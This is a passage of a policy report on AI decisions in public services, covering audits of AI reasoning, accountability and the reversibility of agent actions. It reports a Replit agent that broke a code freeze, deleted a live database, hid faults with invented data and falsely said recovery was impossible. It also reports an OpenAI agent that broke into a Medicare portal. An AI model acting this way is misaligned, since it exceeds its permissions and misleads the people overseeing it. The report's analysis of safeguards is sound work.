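In the agency's case, the old notes change 5% of proposals. An auditor who removed the notes from randomly chosen files and reran them would need about 59 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one changed proposal. If the reasoning mentioned the note in a quarter of the affected cases, an auditor who only read the reasoning would need about 239 files for the same chance of finding a mention. But an auditor has to suspect the notes already to test them by removal, and reading might reveal their influence to an auditor who doesn't. It therefore makes sense to read a sample of the reasoning first, then test any suspected influences by changing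 the inputs.

Even a good test can miss a factor that influences the system. If the tester deletes a claimant's nationality but leaves her place of birth, the system may infer her nationality from her birthplace, and its proposal may not change.

### Whether to hold AI to a higher standard than people

People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasoning. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently attributed their choices to factors that had not influenced them, and overlooked factors that had. A caseworker may sincerely believe she suspended a man's claim over missing payslips, when she would not have suspended it had he been polite on the telephone. Appeal bodies deal with this partly by asking whether the stated reasons justify the decision under the law, and they can ask the same about a decision made by AI.

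No official has perfect self-knowledge, so it would be unreasonable to demand it from an AI system. It is more reasonable to demand that the system be tested more than officials are. Each of the agency's 80 caseworkers handles about 50 proposals a year, so one caseworker's hidden prejudice can affect only those, while a flaw in the AI system can affect all 4,000. The system is also far easier to test, because the agency can run it again on an altered file, whereas a caseworker would remember the original.

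### What a cross-sector rule can demand

A baseline should require institutions to keep any reasoning the system states, along with the action log, the input data and the system version. They should keep the raw reasoning if they can obtain it, and otherwise record that they hold only a summary. They should keep these records at least until the time allowed for an appeal has passed. Regulators and courts should have access to the reasoning, but the public should not, because it may contain personal data and publicity could encourage developers to polish it. The institution should still send the affected person the main reasons for the decision, after checking them against her file.

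Independent checks should be proportionate to the harm a wrong decision could do. For a system that can stop someone's income, an outside auditor should choose a sample of cases, compare the stated reasoning with the action log and change the inputs that matter most. A supplier that claims its system's reasoning is reliable should have to say what it tested. Li and colleagues propose a useful format, in which whoever makes a claim states which property and text it concerns and marks each step of the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed.

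No institution should be able to offer an AI system's stated reasoning as proof of why the system made a decision. Such reasoning is more useful as evidence against a decision than for it. If it mentions a claimant's religion, the agency has a serious matter to investigate. But religion may have played a part even if the reasoning mentions only her income, and the agency needs other evidence to rule that out.

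## Assigning accountability for AI decisions

Evidence about why an AI system stopped a payment is little use to a claimant unless someone has to answer for the decision. The mistake might come from the language model, the supplier's software, the agency's settings or a caseworker's hurried review, and the people responsible for each can plausibly blame the others. A baseline must therefore specify who answers for a decision, to whom, and what can happen if the answer is unsatisfactory.

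### The parts of accountability

The baseline's accountability principle includes a duty to explain, judgement and consequences. It closely matches an influential account by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens calls whoever has to explain their conduct the actor, and whoever questions and judges it the forum. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation. The forum can be a manager, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist.

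If any of these parts is missing, a wrongly suspended claimant will struggle to get the error corrected. Without an actor who must answer for the decision, the agency and its supplier can each send her to the other. Without a forum, the agency can publish an account of the error, but no one is responsible for reading it. Without a duty to explain, an appeal body has to judge the suspension from whatever the agency chooses to send. If the appeal body listens but never rules, the agency has no finding to act on. If its rulings have no consequences, the agency can keep suspending claimants for the same reason.

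Bovens requires only that the forum can impose consequences, not that it always does. He includes informal consequences such as bad publicity, because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. This describes government well, but it is too generous for a binding baseline because bad publicity matters much less to a software supplier the public has never heard of than to a minister.

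### What each party controls, records and reports

When a benefits office uses an AI agent, one company may have trained the model, another may host it and a third may have built the agent. Nannini and colleagues explain that EU law regulates the model and the agent built on it separately, so the model's developer, the agent's provider and the organisation that uses the agent each have their own duties.

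Two texts from Singapore propose a division of labour: the May 2026 version of the IMDA's framework, and the report of that month's scientific meeting by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), which contains the ten principles for agents. The table combines their proposals with some reporting duties that a baseline would need to add.

| Party | Controls | Should record | Should report |
|---|---|---|---|
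| Model developer | The model's training and abilities | The model's origin, version and changes | Important changes to its customers, and harm by its own agents to those affected |
| Platform provider | The computing environment in which agents run | Which agent used which credentials | Security failures, to its customers |
| Agent developer | The agent's tools, instructions and logging | Inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning | Faults and known limits, to the deploying organisation |
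| Deploying organisation | Whether to use the agent, for what and with which permissions | Who authorised the agent and what it did in each case | Decisions to the people affected, and serious incidents to the regulator |
| Individual operator | Approvals and stops, within the authority the organisation gives her | What she saw and what she decided | Errors and near misses, to her employer |
| User | Their own requests and how they use the results | Important requests and answers | Faults they notice, to the deploying organisation |

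One organisation can have several of these roles. If the benefits agency built its own agent, it would be both the agent developer and the deploying organisation.

The IMDA holds that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy, even if somebody else built them. It advises them to cover security, performance and data protection in their contracts with suppliers, and to ask for logs of what the agent did. If a supplier cannot provide adequate controls, the organisation should consider limiting what it uses the agent for. Holding the deploying organisation accountable is sensible, since a welfare office, for example, chose the system and is the only party the claimant has dealt with. But a small town's welfare office has little bargaining power over a large AI company. A baseline should therefore give deploying organisations a right to the records they need to explain a decision.

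Inside the organisation, the IMDA suggests dividing responsibilities among senior leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and the staff who use the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends making a named executive accountable for the risks of the organisation's own AI use. Naming an executive would be a good way to meet the baseline's duty to identify who must answer, because a parliamentary committee can summon one person more easily than four groups.

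The person whose payment stops is not part of this supply chain. She never instructs the agent and may not know it exists, so duties towards users do little for her. The deploying organisation must owe its explanation directly to her.

### Identifying agents and keeping logs

To find out who stopped a payment, an investigator first has to establish which agent acted. Login systems are typically designed for a single human user. If an AI agent used a caseworker's login, she would appear in the records to have stopped the payment herself.

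Bengio and colleagues want each agent to have its own verifiable identity, with credentials that are limited in scope, expire and cannot be transferred to another agent. They cite the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, for the view that an agent should act openly on a person's behalf instead of posing as that person. The IMDA adds that nobody should be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves, and that organisations should record each delegation.

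The IMDA's advice allows an organisation to tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. This is a weakness, because if the supervising agent is itself tied only to another agent, the trail could end without reaching anyone who can appear before a court. This could easily happen in systems that create, copy and delete agents during a single task. A baseline should require every chain of delegation to end with an identifiable person or organisation.

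Bengio and colleagues want logs to include even the plans that an agent rejected. Deployers should protect the logs so that any tampering is evident. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the agents' records consistent.

Even a perfect log only provides evidence of what an agent did. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including research papers, technical documentation and governance frameworks. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 of them, but a way to recover from a wrong action was clearly visible in only two, and a way to challenge an action in only one. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so these counts are not estimates for all agents, and companies may have safeguards that they do not describe in public. Still, the findings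 suggest that developers have put more thought into recording what agents do than into helping the people harmed by it.

Shi and DiFranzo also point out that a person affected by an agent's action may have no way to identify the action she wants to challenge. The benefits agency could solve this cheaply by printing the matching log entry's reference number in each letter.

### When nobody seems responsible

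The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines could leave nobody responsible for some harms. On his account, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee its behaviour. A learning machine can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so Matthias concluded that holding either of them responsible for those actions would be unjust.

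Large organisations had a similar difficulty long before AI. So many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. Bovens says a forum can respond in four ways: hold the organisation accountable, hold the person at the top accountable, pick any member to answer for everyone, or judge each individual by what they contributed. He considers individual judgement the fairest basis for punishment, and thinks picking any member is rarely acceptable outside small bodies such as cabinets. Holding the organisation accountable has the practical advantage that the forum does not first have to work out who did what.

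Existing law often takes this approach, which answers much of Matthias's argument. He was concerned with who deserves blame, but in compensation cases courts often decide only who should bear the loss. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake even if no manager could have foreseen it, and a court can annul an unlawful suspension without finding any official at fault. If the law makes the benefits agency answerable for every suspension, the agency cannot defend itself by saying that its system is unpredictable.

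This reply is weaker for criminal law, because serious offences usually depend on what somebody knew or intended, and a developer may not have intended anything like what its agent did. Legal liability also does little for someone who cannot prove what happened. Contracts can move liability away from the party best able to prevent the harm, as Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained about large AI developers in Britain. Matthias's gap is therefore narrower than he suggested, but in practice some people will still be unable to hold anyone accountable.

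### When the wrong person takes the blame

Responsibility can also fall on someone who could not have prevented the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the pilots in charge, and much of the public discussion then focused on their errors. The legal scholar Melanie Fink uses the term "liability sponge" for a similar danger to people who oversee AI systems.

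The benefits agency could easily put its caseworkers in this position. Each of the 80 caseworkers receives an average of five wrong proposals a year, which would cost claimants €7,500 if she approved them all. If the agency disciplined her for every wrong suspension she signed, it would be blaming her for an error rate that the supplier and her managers largely determine. The agency should have evidence on whether caseworkers can reliably catch such errors before it assigns blame.

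It would be fairer to hold a caseworker personally responsible only for harm she had the information, time and authority to prevent. If she ignored a payslip in the file that plainly disproved the system's proposal, her manager could reasonably discipline her. If the agency gave her two minutes and no access to the file, the manager should answer for that arrangement. Either way, the agency should pay the claimant the full €1,500 without waiting for the internal inquiry to finish.

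### The airline that disowned its chatbot

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline denied liability for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business*, an opinion article by a lawyer. The tribunal in British Columbia observed that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

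The other parts of accountability worked. Moffatt had a tribunal to hear his case and screenshots as evidence, and the airline faced a consequence. The ruling is a small-claims decision that binds only the two parties, but the tribunal did not need a new AI law to reach it. The outcome did depend on a customer willing to bring a case over a few hundred dollars, and many people would have given up.

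### Robodebt

Several forums judged Australia's Robodebt scheme, but for years their judgements barely affected it. The scheme began in 2015 and used automated arithmetic, not AI in the modern sense. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while on benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The system would calculate her income as A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she had truthfully reported none. Unless she could prove otherwise, the government might demand money back.

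Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation. Members of the administrative appeals tribunal later ruled in individual cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, and the government did not appeal them but kept using the method on other people. It did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, when it also conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

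The Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme reported on 7 July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and referred some people for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

The duty to explain failed because the government made people disprove debts that it should have had to justify. The consequences were also inadequate, since a ruling helped hardly anyone except the person who appealed. A baseline could address this second failure by requiring an institution that loses an appeal over a fault in its system to find and correct similar cases. If one claimant showed that the benefits agency's system misread back pay as regular income, the agency would have to check its other suspensions for the same mistake.

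### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare files

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not find out for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

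By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach during a review of past agent runs. The company waited until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, to inform the government, and did so through an email address where the public can send security tips. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

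OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

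Nobody disputed that OpenAI was the actor, but it failed in its duty to inform the forum, so the government could not ask about a breach it did not know had happened. Formal consequences have also been lacking. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. By Bovens's definition, though, the public hearing could count as a consequence.

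On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident, but it did not release the review's findings. One recommendation is to "consider" mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government will also look at options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by AI. Depending on its wording, such an offence could narrow the responsibility gap in criminal law, because prosecutors might not have to prove that anyone intended what the agent did.

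A reporting deadline should start when a company has good reason to think that its agent has harmed someone or entered a system without permission. The company could send a short first report and add details later, so it would have no reason to wait for a complete investigation. The government would need a reporting address that staff monitor around the clock. It would also need its own way to detect breaches, since companies won't report incidents that they never notice or decide to hide.

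### Who pays for the harm

How the law divides losses affects whether anyone prevents them. Suppose an extra check on the benefits agency's system would cost €150,000 a year and prevent half of the 400 wrong suspensions. If none of the 400 would otherwise have been reversed, the check would save claimants €300,000, which is more than it costs. But if the law split the losses equally between the agency, the agent's developer and the model's developer, each would save only €100,000, and none would have a financial reason to pay for the check on its own. If the agency owed claimants the full amount, it would save €300,000 and so have a financial reason to buy the check. It could still use its contracts to recover money from a supplier that was at fault.

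This works only if wronged claimants receive compensation. If only a third did, the agency would again save just €100,000 and might skip the check. The agency should therefore compensate people when it discovers an error, whether or not they have filed a claim.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also lets people seek compensation from the manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the software is part of a device or runs in the cloud. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical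 complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the person shows that it is likely.

For the harms it covers, the directive rejects the idea that unpredictability should excuse the manufacturer of a machine that learns. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, and the directive's preamble says that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by their software updates or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety.

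It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. A patient injured by faulty diagnostic software could claim against its manufacturer, but a claimant who lost €1,500 in arrears, fees and housing generally could not. She would have to claim against the agency under national law, which might require her to prove that an official was at fault. A baseline could spare her from having to prove fault by making the agency liable for any wrong suspension, whatever the cause.

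## Sorting actions by reversibility and making more of them reversible

Compensation cannot repair every harm, so a baseline also has to address reversibility before an AI system acts. This is difficult because most actions are only partly reversible, and the same action can be easy to undo in one respect and impossible in another.

### What it takes to undo an action

Reversibility has at least five dimensions. The most obvious is technical undo, which means putting a record or an object back as it was. The second is any available legal remedy, such as an appeal or a claim for damages. The third is repair, which means that the affected person ends up roughly where she would have been without the mistake. The fourth is how long any of this remains possible, and the fifth is the cost, which somebody has to pay.

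A claimant whose benefits were wrongly suspended might win her appeal after three months and receive all her arrears. The agency's records would show the decision as reversed. But if her landlord had evicted her after two months, the money would have come too late to keep her in her home. If she had borrowed money to buy food, she would also have had to cover any interest herself.

Institutions have an incentive to look only at technical undo, because they control it and can measure it easily. A baseline exists to protect the person affected, so it should put more weight on repair.

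The window for undoing an action also has to be longer than people take to discover the error. If staff usually notice a wrongly deleted file after 40 days but the agency keeps backups for only 30, the deletion is irreversible in practice.

### A procedure for sorting actions

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from the Singapore company Two Much Labs, gives the most detailed scheme for AI agents. It sorts actions into five levels: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the institution can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A log of every change could meet only the first of these conditions.

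An action is compensable if a further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited and predictable cost. In this scheme, the party on whose authority the agent acts judges what is acceptable. That works when a company's agent edits the company's own files, but it works badly for decisions about other people. The benefits agency might consider back payment an acceptable equivalent, while the evicted claimant would not. A baseline should require equivalence to be judged from the affected person's position.

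With that change, an institution could sort its actions as follows:

1. List the important effects of the action, including effects on outsiders. The IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale.
2. Check each effect against the three conditions for exact restoration.
3. If an effect fails any of them, look for a further step that would leave the affected person about as well off, and estimate its cost.
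4. Compare the time window with the time staff usually need to notice and confirm such an error.
5. Record who would pay for the recovery, and who would bear the loss until then.
6. Give the action the level of its least reversible important effect. If nobody knows the level, treat the action as irreversible.
7. Try out the recovery before relying on it.

The table applies this procedure to six actions. Published model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model.

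| Action | Technical undo | Legal remedy | Repair | Time window | Who pays | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file with a backup | Restore the copy | Rarely needed | Complete, unless someone needed the file meanwhile | Until the backup expires | The institution | Restorable |
| Sending an email | None after delivery | Damages, for example for a breach of confidence | A correction helps, but the reader still knows the contents | A few seconds, if the mail system holds messages back | The sender and anyone the email exposes | Irreversible |
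| Making a bank transfer | Needs the recipient or another bank | A claim against the recipient | Complete if the money returns quickly | Until the recipient spends or moves it | The payer, until the money returns | Hard to recover |
| Suspending a benefit | Restart payments and pay arrears | Appeal | Good at first, poor after an eviction | Until the claimant misses rent or other bills | The claimant first, then the agency | Compensable, later irreversible |
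| Performing surgery | Rarely possible | Damages | Further treatment may help | Depends on the operation | The patient, and the hospital or insurer | Irreversible |
| Publishing model weights | None after others copy them | Action against users whom someone can identify | None for victims of misuse | Until the first download | Anyone harmed by misuse | Irreversible |

These levels are starting points, because details can change them. A transfer between two accounts that the same company owns is restorable. An email that moves an internal meeting to the wrong day can be corrected with a second email. The level of a suspension changes over time, so the agency would have to say how many days it has to reverse one before the claimant is likely to suffer lasting harm.

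The name of an action can therefore be misleading about whether it can be undone. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and then reopened it. In the versions tested, Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain web form, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a more elaborate editor.

Careful people can also disagree about how reversible an action is. The IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, scored its IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos counts password resets and access requests among the 60% of requests that are low in severity and fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials under "hard to recover". Their stricter view seems better here, because revoking wrongly granted access takes seconds but doesn't undo the disclosure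 of any salary records the person has already read.

Their own labels also need checking. They drafted levels for 536 tools that agents can use, and one author then reviewed a sample of 148. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. He mostly approved an AI system's suggestions in batches, so the comparison cannot establish which ratings were right. But it does show that people may apply a written scale of reversibility inconsistently. A regulator could reduce the disagreement by publishing worked examples for common actions.

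### When reversible actions add up

A series of actions can be irreversible even when each action is reversible, so sorting actions one at a time can miss the danger. Suppose a document system keeps the 30 most recent earlier versions of each file. Anyone can undo a single edit, but if an agent saves 31 small edits overnight, the system no longer has the original.

Recovery may also depend on the order of the steps. In one test task from *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to clean up a software project whose history contains leaked passwords. Coworkers' unfinished work survives only as leftover data in that same history, so the agent must rescue the work before purging the passwords, or the purge will destroy it permanently.

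Other harms come from combinations of actions. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, and neither does opening a web page, but an agent that does both can disclose the file, because a web request can carry data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats any outgoing connection as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of agents under attack, they could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. Their rule would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that pauses agents before they change anything would have paused 18. In harmless runs, their rule would have added only nine pauses to the simpler rule's 1,895. All of its advantage came from treating web visits as possible disclosures, and the recordings involved a single, older model, so the result supports checking combinations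 more than it supports this particular rule.

Large numbers of actions create two further problems. Even a dependable undo sometimes fails, and if it fails independently in 1% of cases, the chance of at least one failure in 100 actions is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). People may also be unable to reverse many actions in time, even when each is easy to reverse on its own. Suppose a faulty update made the benefits agency's AI agent wrongly suspend 4,000 people's benefits at once, and each of the 80 caseworkers could correct one case a day. The last claimant would wait 50 working days, or ten weeks, and miss €1,400.

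An institution should classify each action an agent may take, as well as the combined effect of everything the agent may do in a day or during one task.

### Why irreversible actions deserve extra caution

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why decision-makers should be reluctant to do things they cannot undo. Arrow and Fisher considered whether a government should develop a natural area. If it preserves the area, it can still build there later, when it knows more about what the area is worth, but if it builds now, it cannot use what it learns later. They showed that simply comparing the expected benefits leads to too much building, even if the government is indifferent to risk. Henry called this the "irreversibility effect". Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

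A small example shows how large this value can be. Suppose an action gains 100 with probability 0.7 and loses 200 otherwise.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with no way to undo it | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 10 |
| Pay 5 to wait and learn the truth, then act only if the action is good | 0.7 × 100 − 5 | 65 |
| Act now, and pay 20 for a full undo if the action turns out badly | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 | 64 |

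Acting now would pass a plain cost-benefit test, because its expected value of 10 is positive. But waiting is worth 55 more, since it avoids an expected loss of 60 at a cost of 5. Being able to undo the action is worth almost as much as waiting and involves no delay. It would be the best choice if it cost less than about 17 instead of 20. This is a good reason to spend money on reversibility, especially where delay is expensive.

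But the undo has to work. If it recovered only three quarters of the loss and still cost 20, acting now would be worth 49. The decision-maker also has to learn something by waiting. If the benefits agency held a file for two weeks and nobody looked at it, the delay would cost 5 without improving the decision, so the value would fall from 10 to 5.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. A stroke patient may lose the ability to speak while a hospital checks its triage software, and a family may lose its home while an agency double-checks an application for emergency help. If waiting in the example carried a 30% chance of an additional loss of 200, it would be worth only 5, and acting immediately would be better. A rule that required caution only about acting would therefore fail to protect people from harm caused by delay. Institutions can avoid this by sorting the effects of doing nothing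 by the same procedure, and being cautious about whichever option rules out more future choices.

People also learn some things only by acting. For example, an agency cannot fully predict how claimants will respond to a new letter without sending some. It makes sense to start with a small group whose cases staff can correct by hand, because the agency learns from the trial and keeps most of its choices open.

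### Ways to make an action reversible

How reversible an action is depends partly on how an institution sets up its systems. The simplest improvement is to take a snapshot, a copy of the system's state that staff can restore later. Restoring it is called a rollback.

Rollback can destroy work that people did after the snapshot. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on text files, an agent made a bad edit and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. When a program compared and merged the file versions instead, it removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the program left the conflict for a person to resolve. If the benefits agency restored Monday's payment records on Friday, it would undo a wrong suspension but also lose every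 change of address made since Monday. A test of rollback should therefore check that later work survives.

A snapshot of one system does not help much when a task changes several systems. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long-running database operations. A saga divides an operation into steps and pairs each step with a compensating transaction that cancels its effect, so that either the whole operation finishes or its completed steps are cancelled. If the first two steps succeed and the third fails, the system compensates for the second step and then the first.

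Suppose the agency's AI agent stops a payment, tells the housing office to stop a rent supplement and then fails to produce a letter explaining why. A saga would undo the completed steps by having the housing office restore the supplement and then restarting the payment. This may not return everything to its earlier state, because the housing office may already have contacted the landlord. It is therefore safer to leave the step that can't be undone until every other step has succeeded.

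*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt this idea to AI agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions, which a separate undo agent can reverse, and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep the changes. POLAR's own method works out a recovery sequence before the agent acts, so a person can inspect it before approving. But the method does not simulate the complete state after the action, so the recovery could still fail if the action changes something the recovery sequence depends on.

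Staging means an agent makes its changes in a copy or a waiting area before they reach the live system. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a cleaning company whose agent processes forms about completed jobs. The agent could overwrite a correct record and affect what people are paid. A consultant added a second agent that holds new records in a temporary space and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake. The article also suggests leaving critical changes, such as database updates, to a fixed script. A script is more predictable than an agent and can produce an "undo file" that records the original state or the exact steps needed to restore it.

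Delayed execution gives people time to cancel. Some email programs hold each message for a few seconds after the user presses "send", which makes an otherwise irreversible action briefly reversible. The delay has to be long enough for people to catch the mistake. A sender can notice a missing attachment in a few seconds, but a claimant needs days to find her payslips.

Spending limits, which can cap money or the number of actions, keep the total damage small enough to repair, though they do not undo anything. The benefits agency screens about 400 files per working day and normally proposes 16 suspensions. If a faulty update made its agent suspend everyone, and staff took five days to notice, the agent would stop 2,000 people's payments. With a limit of 30 suspensions a day, it would stop 150, which the 80 caseworkers could correct in about two days.

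Limits on an agent's actions have to be enforced outside the agent. In guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, the IMDA advises organisations to enforce human approval through the system where possible, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The same reasoning applies to spending limits.

### What rollback achieves for AI agents

The best measurements of rollback come from software work. Zhuang and colleagues built AgentRewind, which saves an agent's files and working context (the conversation and tool results it draws on) before each decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point to return to. AgentRewind restores the files and context from that point, then adds a short note on what went wrong.

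OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 engineering tasks without rollback and 87.8% with it. Each task had a hidden checklist of requirements, and after each attempt the agent learned only which requirement it had failed first. On another set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

They also took 50 failed runs and had two identical copies of the agent pick up each one where it had stopped. The copy that could only continue forwards rescued 8% of the runs, while the copy with AgentRewind rescued 30%. This is a fairer comparison, since both copies started from the same mistakes. Most of the runs still failed, even with a good way to undo actions.

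One case shows how rollback can be better than repairing damage afterwards. An agent had to fix a program for astronomical images and catalogue some files, while leaving six deliberately faulty files unchanged. It ran the catalogue tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the faulty files. An agent without rollback made new faulty files, but their contents did not match the originals. Another strategy restarted the whole task 26 times, which restored the files but discarded the finished repairs to the program each time. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the mistake, kept its repairs to the program and met all ten requirements.

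These results measure how often agents finish their work, not how much harm rollback prevents. The agents also had a program that reliably detected and reported their failures. A benefits office has no such check for mistaken suspensions, so its AI agent might never find the ones it should undo.

### Why rollback stops at outside systems

AgentRewind restores only the folder in which the agent works, so it cannot undo a network request or a call to another company's service. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains this limit by distinguishing an agent's context from the state of the world. Developers can always cut the context back to an earlier point because it is only data, but they can restore the outside world only as far as the action allows.

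An action can be harder to undo when another organisation controls the records, because its staff may refuse to change them and the organisation may already have acted on the information. A manager at Rubrik told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo. Rubrik sells a rollback product for agents, so he had little commercial reason to mention this weakness.

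Restoring an agent without also restoring its environment can be worse than not rolling back at all. When Zhuang and colleagues disabled file restoration in AgentRewind, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% without any rollback. After such a rollback, the agent's context no longer matched its environment. The consequences could be more serious when outside systems are involved. For example, an agent restored to a point before it paid an invoice might pay it again. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, which records irreversible effects to limit what an agent repeats after a rollback.

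Institutions can agree to extend this boundary. The benefits agency could ask the housing office to wait 14 days before acting on a suspension notice, giving the agency time to withdraw it. The agency still couldn't take back information that had already reached the landlord, so it should delay that message too.

### The Replit database

In the best-known case of an AI agent destroying data, the data was recovered. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from plain-language instructions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts his posts. On 12 July he praised the prototype he had built in a few hours, and by 17 July he had spent more than $600 on top of his subscription and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

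On 18 July Lemkin found that the agent had been covering up faults with invented data and false reports. He then discovered that it had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without permission, and SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze and the warnings were only instructions, and the agent was still technically able to delete the data. SaaStr also admitted it had never imagined that the preview and development versions of its app would share one database.

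When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and on 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, while a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the company's saved checkpoints had reversed the mistake. Both accounts could be true if Lemkin started the rollback himself.

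Lemkin kept using the service. On 20 July he complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a mode for planning without changing code. TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* reports that he also promised a refund and an investigation into the cause. The spokesperson later said the agent now searches Replit's documentation before answering questions about recovery.

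The deletion was technically reversible. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. But Lemkin initially believed the agent, and a less persistent user might have rebuilt the database by hand or run out of time to recover it. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim. Safer still would be to give users recovery instructions from a source the agent cannot alter and have them practise a restoration before they need one.

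They would also have to repeat the exercise when the supplier changes its product. Replit now states that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option. That option covers only the development database, and the live one needs a separate procedure. Someone who tried to recover data the way Lemkin did in 2025 could therefore get nothing back. But his accident is less likely to happen again, because the two databases are separate and changes during development no longer directly affect live data.

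### Fourteen days' notice at the benefits agency

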